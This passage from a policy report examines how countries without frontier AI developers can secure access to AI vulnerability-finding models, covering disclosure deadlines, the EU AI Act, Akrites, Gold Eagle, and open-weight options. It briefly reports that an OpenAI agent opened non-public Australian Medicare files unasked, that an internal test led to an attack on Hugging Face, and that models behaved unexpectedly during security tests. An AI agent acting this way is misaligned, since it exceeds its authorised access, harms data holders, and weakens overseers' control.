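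The update contained less than a reader in April might have expected. It gave totals, a few examples and the results of outside tests of the model, but did not list what the partners had fixed. Anthropic said it could not give full details of partners' findings without putting users at risk, and promised to release much more once patches were widely installed. It had originally promised to report only what could be disclosed, which it and its partners decided.

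flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) told companies to treat 6 July as a checkpoint and not to pay extra for Mythos until somebody had independently verified what it could do. Anthropic did not provide an independent check, but it had never promised one.

Anthropic was less punctual in disclosing individual flaws. In June VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious bugs that had passed the deadline. The extra time can protect people whose software still has no patch, but it also weakens the threat of publication, a finder's main means of pressing a slow vendor.

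### Who learns of a flaw first

Anthropic reports software flaws to the software's maker or maintainer first. Its disclosure policy contains no step for warning governments, American or foreign, before publication. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic takes the report to an outside vulnerability coordinator, and a national agency may learn of the flaw that way. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also provides for reports to vendors and open-source maintainers.

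There is a good reason not to tell governments about an unpatched flaw. Every additional person who knows might leak it, and many intelligence agencies would rather use a flaw than see it fixed. Warning every government would be more dangerous than warning none. But the secrecy harms a ministry that could have disconnected a vulnerable server for two weeks if it had known.

Glasswing's partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Anthropic as saying that partners had asked for confidentiality and it was part of their agreements. Some feared that criminals would target them if their membership became known. While this restriction applied, a bank that found a weakness common to many banks would have been unable to warn the others.

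In May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms, according to Quartz (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, had written to Anthropic that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic had started telling partners about the new terms the week before his letter, so the letter alone did not cause the change, though other lawmakers had also been pressing. American banks with access were already passing findings to smaller banks without it. Partners still decide whether to share, however, and a partner that tells its home regulator does not have to tell anyone in Ghana.

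The law requires some companies to tell a government, but the duty usually falls on the maker of the software.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the report | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | Anthropic | A flaw it has confirmed | The maker as soon as possible; the public normally within 90 days, or 30 to 45 days for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |
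| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | A national response team and ENISA, within 24 hours |
| China's vulnerability rule of 2021 | Makers of network products in China | The maker learns of a flaw in its product | The industry ministry, within two days |

If Claude finds a flaw in a router made by a German company, Anthropic tells the company but has no duty to tell the German government. Under the European rule, the company must tell the authorities only if it learns that attackers are already using the flaw, which happens with very few flaws. Governments therefore hear about attacks in progress but get almost no advance notice of what the models are finding.

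China's rule gives its government much earlier notice because it covers flaws that nobody has attacked yet. It encourages, but does not require, people who find flaws to report them to the ministry. It also forbids them to give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a maker bound by the rule, the Chinese government could learn of it within two days, while the German government hears nothing until publication. The Chinese government could be among the first to know what Anthropic's models found, though Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using them.

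### A new deadline for everyone

On 16 November, Anthropic shortened the deadlines that will apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Makers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws, down from 90. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

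Anthropic argues that the old disclosure deadlines were based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same bug in the meantime, and that this is no longer true. If attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway, a long wait mostly keeps defenders from learning about it. Google's Project Zero is also shortening its deadline, but more slowly, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

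ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, who objected that overworked maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The change also affects people who never deal with Anthropic. An administrator in Lagos who needs six weeks to test an update could previously finish before Anthropic published the full details, but now usually cannot. Anthropic can wait longer to publish them when a patch is unusually hard to install or very many systems need it, but the Nigerian government has no say in that decision.

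### What the EU AI Act can reach

Few countries have given themselves any legal power over foreign developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions it lists are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies that test models can act on the results. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the sample, but they cannot license or tax the companies those rules are meant for.

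The EU's AI Act goes much further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model itself or appoint experts to test it. It can also tell the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

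The Act covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market. Under its definition, a developer does this when it first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, even if the customer pays nothing or uses free credits. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a model supplied only to selected partners can count.

In April all the named Glasswing partners were American, so Anthropic could have argued that it had not supplied Mythos Preview in the EU. Europeans used Firefox patches that the model had helped to produce, but the patches did not give them access to the model. The argument became much weaker once Anthropic extended access to organisations in France, Germany and other member states. The argument hardly matters for Mythos 5, because the public Fable 5 runs on the same model and Anthropic sells it in Europe.

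The Act has less power over a model that a developer keeps for its own research and tests, even though OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. A developer can also avoid the Act by not offering a model in the EU. If the Commission used its strongest power and had a model withdrawn, European defenders would also lose it, while attackers could switch to an open model.

The Commission sent information requests in August, the month its powers began. It can fine a developer that gives false or incomplete answers, but a request by itself does not change a model or give anyone access to it. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. The Commission's new powers may have strengthened ENISA's position, but ENISA's talks with Anthropic had begun well before August.

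Whether people elsewhere benefit from European enforcement depends on what the Commission asks for. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a developer can keep the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europe full documents and other countries very little. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much. Each view can be right about different measures. If the Commission made Anthropic strengthen a filter, users in Kenya would probably get the stronger filter, but the Kenyan government might never see a risk assessment written for Brussels.

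### The Medicare files

An Australian case shows how the four parts of accountability work when a developer's own agent causes the problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI did not tell the government for at least ten weeks after the agent opened the files. For much of that time, OpenAI did not know what had happened. Once it found out, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it learned. A few days to check the facts would have been reasonable, but a delay of several weeks is harder to defend, because whatever let the agent in might also have let in someone who meant harm.

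Australian law does not fit such a case well. Its data breach rules require an organisation that holds personal information to notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. These rules are aimed mainly at the organisation that lost control of the data, in this case the government, but they could cover OpenAI if the files contained personal information and OpenAI kept a copy. The criminal offence of unauthorised access generally requires that a person meant to get in and knew they had no right to. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that about a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for.

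On 6 October OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary hearing. Parliamentary committees there can usually order people to attend, answer questions and hand over documents. Parliament can punish a refusal as contempt, with up to six months in prison for a person or a fine of A$25,000 for a company. The fine is trivial for OpenAI, and a summons is hard to enforce against an executive in San Francisco.

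The hearing let legislators question OpenAI directly, less than four weeks after the government learned of the incident. The committee could not fine the company for opening the files or order it to change its agents. It can recommend that the government take these steps, but the government would first need a law that allows them.

American legislators do not always get answers either. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about incidents in which its models behaved unexpectedly during security tests. The office asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for checking the logs. It had asked this on 10 August, but Anthropic's reply did not address it. A letter from a member of Congress does not compel a reply, but a congressional committee can subpoena an American company and enforce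 the subpoena far more easily than an Australian parliamentary committee could.

### Pledges that a developer can take back

Where the law does not bind a developer, people abroad depend on what it has promised. Anthropic's best-known promise, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, was to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough for them. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause.

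The argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023, when it adopted the pledge. The new condition also removes the pledge when people would need it most, since the pressure to cut corners is greatest when rivals are close.

The revision dropped the commitment to pause, but it also introduced regular risk reports, which give outsiders more information. A foreign government that had based its plans on the pause had no say in the change and no remedy. Anthropic launched Glasswing six weeks later, and nothing stops it from revising its Glasswing commitments in the same way.

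A developer can publish a new version of its safety policy on the day it takes effect, and the only immediate penalty is damage to its reputation. Reputation matters more to Anthropic than to many companies because it markets itself as more careful than its competitors. Governments also repeal laws and sometimes break treaties, but a legislature usually has to debate a repeal in public, and a company that relied on the old law can often ask for a transition period.

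### Is restricted release a sales tactic?

That reputation also has commercial value, and some critics think it was the main purpose of Glasswing. Schneier called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. *Security expert* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports a technology insider's view that Anthropic's warnings are hype meant to help it corner the market. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets free publicity, and partners who build their work around the product during a free trial may become paying customers.

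flyingpenguin supports the charge with tests. Using the cheaper public models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, an open-source tool produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and two of them matched flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. Another group took about four hours to reproduce a FreeBSD exploit with the older Opus 4.6. Matching a known flaw is easier than finding it first, however, since the tester knows which code to examine.

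Independent tests also support part of Anthropic's claim. In the ExploitBench results that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. That lead in writing exploits would justify withholding the model, but it does not resolve Schneier's doubt, which is about finding flaws.

Withholding the model also cost Anthropic sales, at least until it released Fable 5 in June. The amount is unclear, because some US officials feared Anthropic was short of computing power, and a company in that position loses fewer sales by limiting its customers.

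Anthropic's defenders can reply that its motive does not change the result, since a patched router is equally safe whether Anthropic wanted to protect the router's owner or impress investors. Mosk's finding that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures comes from public records, so it does not depend on trusting Anthropic.

The reply works for fixes that people have already installed, but not for claims that only Anthropic can check, such as the 129,000 flaws that partners reported. A company that profits from a large number has a reason to choose the method that produces one. The reply also does not help a Japanese insurer deciding whether to rely on Mythos for the next five years. The insurer needs to know what Anthropic will do if protecting foreign customers stops being good for business, and it cannot learn that from last year's patches.

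## What could give other countries more dependable protection?

A foreign insurer or ministry that depends on Mythos cannot force Anthropic or the US government to keep supplying it. It can ask for a promise of continued supply, keep a substitute ready, or improve its own security so that losing the model does less harm. Woodward and Rogoyski offer the fullest plan for combining these measures. In an August 2026 article, they recommend several layers of protection for countries without a frontier developer: guaranteed access, open-weight models on domestic machines, computing shared with other countries, trained people and ordinary security work. They advise against relying on just one layer because each can fail.

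### Guaranteed access

Under the plan, allied governments would negotiate with the US government over models as they already do over energy and weapons. It would publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where it can, and owe them a remedy if it breaks the agreement. Allies would then have some protection against another order like the one in June 2026.

A guarantee costs little money, but the US government may want something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a deal for a huge AI data centre. Some countries have more to bargain with. Woodward and Rogoyski mention the Netherlands, whose company ASML leads the world in advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, whose company TSMC dominates the production of advanced chips. Kenya has no such advantage, though it could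 negotiate as part of a group.

The Pentagon has non-binding security-of-supply arrangements with Britain, Japan, India and others, in which each side agrees to give priority to the other's urgent defence orders. A similar arrangement for AI models would make it more embarrassing for the United States to cut off other countries suddenly, but a president who thought a model dangerous could still do so.

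A bank can also ask its supplier for notice and a transition period. These terms protect it against a commercial decision by Anthropic but not against an export order, which Anthropic must obey whatever its contracts say. In June, customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, keep an open-weight model in reserve, and practise switching. The producing countries are the United States and China, so many governments would have to trust a Chinese service with security work to follow this advice fully.

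A narrower proposal is to keep selected defenders connected when a government cuts off a model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out how defenders could get privileged access. Developers could verify national cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries beforehand, so that an order to cut off a model could exempt them by name. The Commerce Department's June exemption for selected American organisations worked similarly. But a permanent list of foreign defenders would probably have the same selection problem as Glasswing, because governments would fill it with close allies and large operators.

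Allies also have a historical reason to doubt such promises. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe was a US ally but still paid for its own system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

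Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, illustrates why allies want a system of their own, but it is a poor guide to how they could get one in AI. EU governments approved Galileo in 2002, and it offered its first services in December 2016. A navigation satellite can still be useful after ten years, but an AI model that matches today's best falls behind within months, so Europe would have to keep building new ones.

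American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign customers hurts them too. People who trust American supply can point to this and to how short the June shutdown of Fable was. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that commercial pressure matters, but the government overrode it once, and they expect governments to reuse a power after showing that it works.

A worldwide agreement on access is further off. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument from Chatham House, a London think tank, that great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments while private companies hold the data on what their models can do. Chatham House expects real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it. The United Nations has had one modest institution of this kind since May 2024, a directory of officials whom other governments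 can contact about a cyber incident, but it gives nobody access to a model.

### A shared body for handling flaws

Another weakness is that each developer decides for itself what to scan and whom to tell. The independent body that Anthropic suggested in April would address this. The nearest thing to such a body is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and fifteen other founders. The announcement does not mention Anthropic's suggestion.

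Akrites is meant to give maintainers one tested fix instead of many uncoordinated reports. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, estimated in August that 30% of the thousands of reports he had received were duplicates.

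Akrites has few powers. Maintainers decide whether to accept a fix, and Akrites takes over only if a critical package has no active maintainer. It cannot make anyone install a patch or give anyone access to a model, and it does not cover a ministry's closed software. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September and promised to publish its code. A national response team in Ghana could then run its own copy.

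Each Akrites member pays a fee and lends between one and ten engineers. With a little over 20 founding members, that gives Akrites roughly 20 to 200 engineers.

It is hard to call this body independent. Its founders include the AI developers whose findings it will handle. Of the 19 founders in the announcement, none is a government and only Ericsson and Vodafone are based outside the United States. Eli Schwartz, an open-source developer whose message Perez (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, accused companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft of putting users at risk themselves. The companies do supply the tools that produce the flood of reports, and they now also have a large say in how to handle it. Still, overworked volunteers will probably prefer a tested fix to several reports of the same bug.

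The US government opened its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. It belongs to the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anyone can report a flaw to it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as a voluntary system that coordinates who scans what, checks the findings and helps distribute patches. Any resulting open-source fixes would help people in every country.

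But Gold Eagle is an American programme for American needs. The White House (2026) credits "American critical infrastructure companies" with helping to build it. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that by 29 July the administration had not explained how companies could take part or how it would keep reported flaws confidential. A foreign government may also hesitate to report flaws to a system that the Pentagon helps to run, since the Pentagon could learn of them before other countries have a patch. China's compulsory reporting rule raises the same worry about Beijing.

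Organisations with enough money can buy fixes instead. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell service writes patches for old versions of open-source software that customers still use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers, far more than Akrites has. The early users it names are large American and Canadian financial companies. A hospital with old software needs the service just as much but may not be able to pay for it.

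### Two older arrangements that cross borders

The CVE programme shows the danger of a worldwide service that one government pays for. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with US government money. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended it for eleven months at the last moment. Administrators in Nairobi and Lyon use the programme to identify software flaws, but they had no say in the contract.

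Members of the programme's board responded by announcing a foundation that would find other sources of money. In May 2025 ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which it had planned before the scare. A second database is useful if the first one fails, but administrators will need more time to work out which patch they need if each region gives the same flaw a different number.

Microsoft has shared details of software flaws across borders since 2008 through its Active Protections Program. The company tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that they can update their antivirus products and network filters. A hospital that uses one of these products can block an attack while it is still testing the patch, and it does not have to apply to Microsoft.

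The programme works only if members keep the details secret. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking them. After the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, amid suspicion of another leak, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. These companies now get a written description when the patch comes out. The restriction made leaks less likely but took some early protection away from the companies' customers. Akrites would face the same choice if a company bound by the Chinese rule wanted to join.

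### Open-weight models on a country's own machines

A government that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre can keep using it without anyone's permission and without sending code or data abroad. The main drawback is that the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need the best model. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself in July.

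They estimate that a national facility for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A single installation would be cheaper. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. The equipment would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters, and it would use roughly 100 kilowatts. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, and would also need engineers. Electricity would be a minor problem for one installation. Ethiopia, for example, has about 9,500 megawatts of generating capacity, according to Gorsky. A one-gigawatt AI data centre would take more than a tenth of that.

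Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, the French developer Mistral and others defended open-weight models in a joint statement on 24 July, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Some signatories profit from open models, NVIDIA, for example, by selling chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, did not sign the original statement and argued the opposite in Washington that week. The US government has itself taken some precautions against relying on a few suppliers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep control of their own systems.

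This approach is vulnerable because Chinese developers or their government could stop the supply of newer models. In July the US government was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Such restrictions could affect foreign customers who run the models through American cloud companies, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies of the parameters. A government that does so can keep using the models it has stored, but attackers may move on to better ones.

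### National and shared computing

A country that trained its own frontier models would no longer depend on foreign developers, but almost no country can afford to keep doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched a $300 million run in 2026 would need about $1 billion in 2027 and $3.7 billion in 2028. Growth may slow as power, money and data run short. Better methods also halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a determined country can always build a model as good as last year's best, but it may be able to download a similar one for free.

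Governments are spending a lot anyway, mostly on computing power and on models for national languages. The British and EU figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Government | What it has announced | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including four or five data centres with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips; electricity at about twice the American price |
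| UK | £2 billion for public computing by 2030; £500 million for British AI companies, from April 2026; a £750 million supercomputer planned for 2030 | American frontier models |
| Japan | More than ¥10 trillion in support for chips and AI by 2030, announced in November 2024 | Global supply chains |
| India | About ₹104 billion for its national AI programme, approved in March 2024 | Foreign chips and capital |
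| Canada | C$2 billion for AI computing, in the 2024 budget | Mostly American chips |
| African Union | A continental AI strategy, adopted in July 2024; a proposed $60 billion fund, in a declaration of April 2025 | Foreign chips, cloud services and investors |

None of this money buys a right to use Mythos. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the national projects it tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concluded that building a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly shifts that reliance to other American technology.

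In Schwab and colleagues' summary, the policy researcher Anton Leicht calls the drive for AI sovereignty a misjudged reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery", and thinks they can achieve more by governing how people use AI. Gorsky considers a ten-year plan for African computing an evasion of the immediate problem, however useful it may be later, because attackers will have comparable models long before the ten years are up.

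Countries can lower the cost by sharing supercomputers. EU members already buy them together through an organisation called EuroHPC, and in 2026 India got a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips. The partners still have to agree who may use a shared machine first if several are under attack at once. They may also need an American licence to buy more chips.

Britain, though rich, has been more successful at testing AI models than at building the computing capacity to train them. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of its public computing programme, uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. AISI's skill at testing probably helped it get Mythos Preview early, because developers want good tests. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that testing and the staff for it cost tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than training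 a model. But good tests do not guarantee access, since AISI reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1.

### Maintainers, response teams and ordinary security

Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money will almost certainly gain more from patching, good password practice and monitoring than from training a model. In the two-country example, Country B more than doubled its protection just by updating its systems as reliably as Country A.

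The work still costs a lot. In *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, Kumari describes what IBM and Red Hat estimated for an imaginary flaw in JAXB, a tool that Java programs use to exchange data. The flaw might be in 285,000 business applications, and fixing them one by one would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. IBM and Red Hat sell a service that reduces this work, so they have a reason to estimate high. On their figures, an office with 40 such applications would need 800 hours, or about five months of one engineer's time, to fix a single flaw.

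Funding for open-source maintainers helps people in every country. In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies gave $12.5 million for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Germany has used public money to support projects such as curl since 2022. The main obstacle is free riding, as Varian's model would predict, because other governments can let Germany pay.

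A national response team passes on warnings, tells local organisations what to patch first, helps them after an attack and gives developers abroad somebody to contact. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private security firms that member states can call in after a serious attack. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware, and the United States later promised it $25 million for better defences, a quarter of the list price of the credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing.

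Africa's common rules have advanced slowly. The African Union adopted a cybersecurity convention in 2014, but it took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications needed to come into force. Gorsky instead wants African governments to join international networks that share information about attacks, adopt rules that European institutions have already written, and open talks with AI developers. He points out that police forces across the continent have worked together to dismantle thousands of fraud operations within months. The plan also needs money for staff, because information about attacks is only useful to an organisation that has people to act on it.

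Ordinary security measures cannot remove a flaw that nobody has found, such as one in a ministry's locally written tax system. A national response team that runs an open-weight model could look for flaws in such systems first, if the ministry has the right to examine the code.
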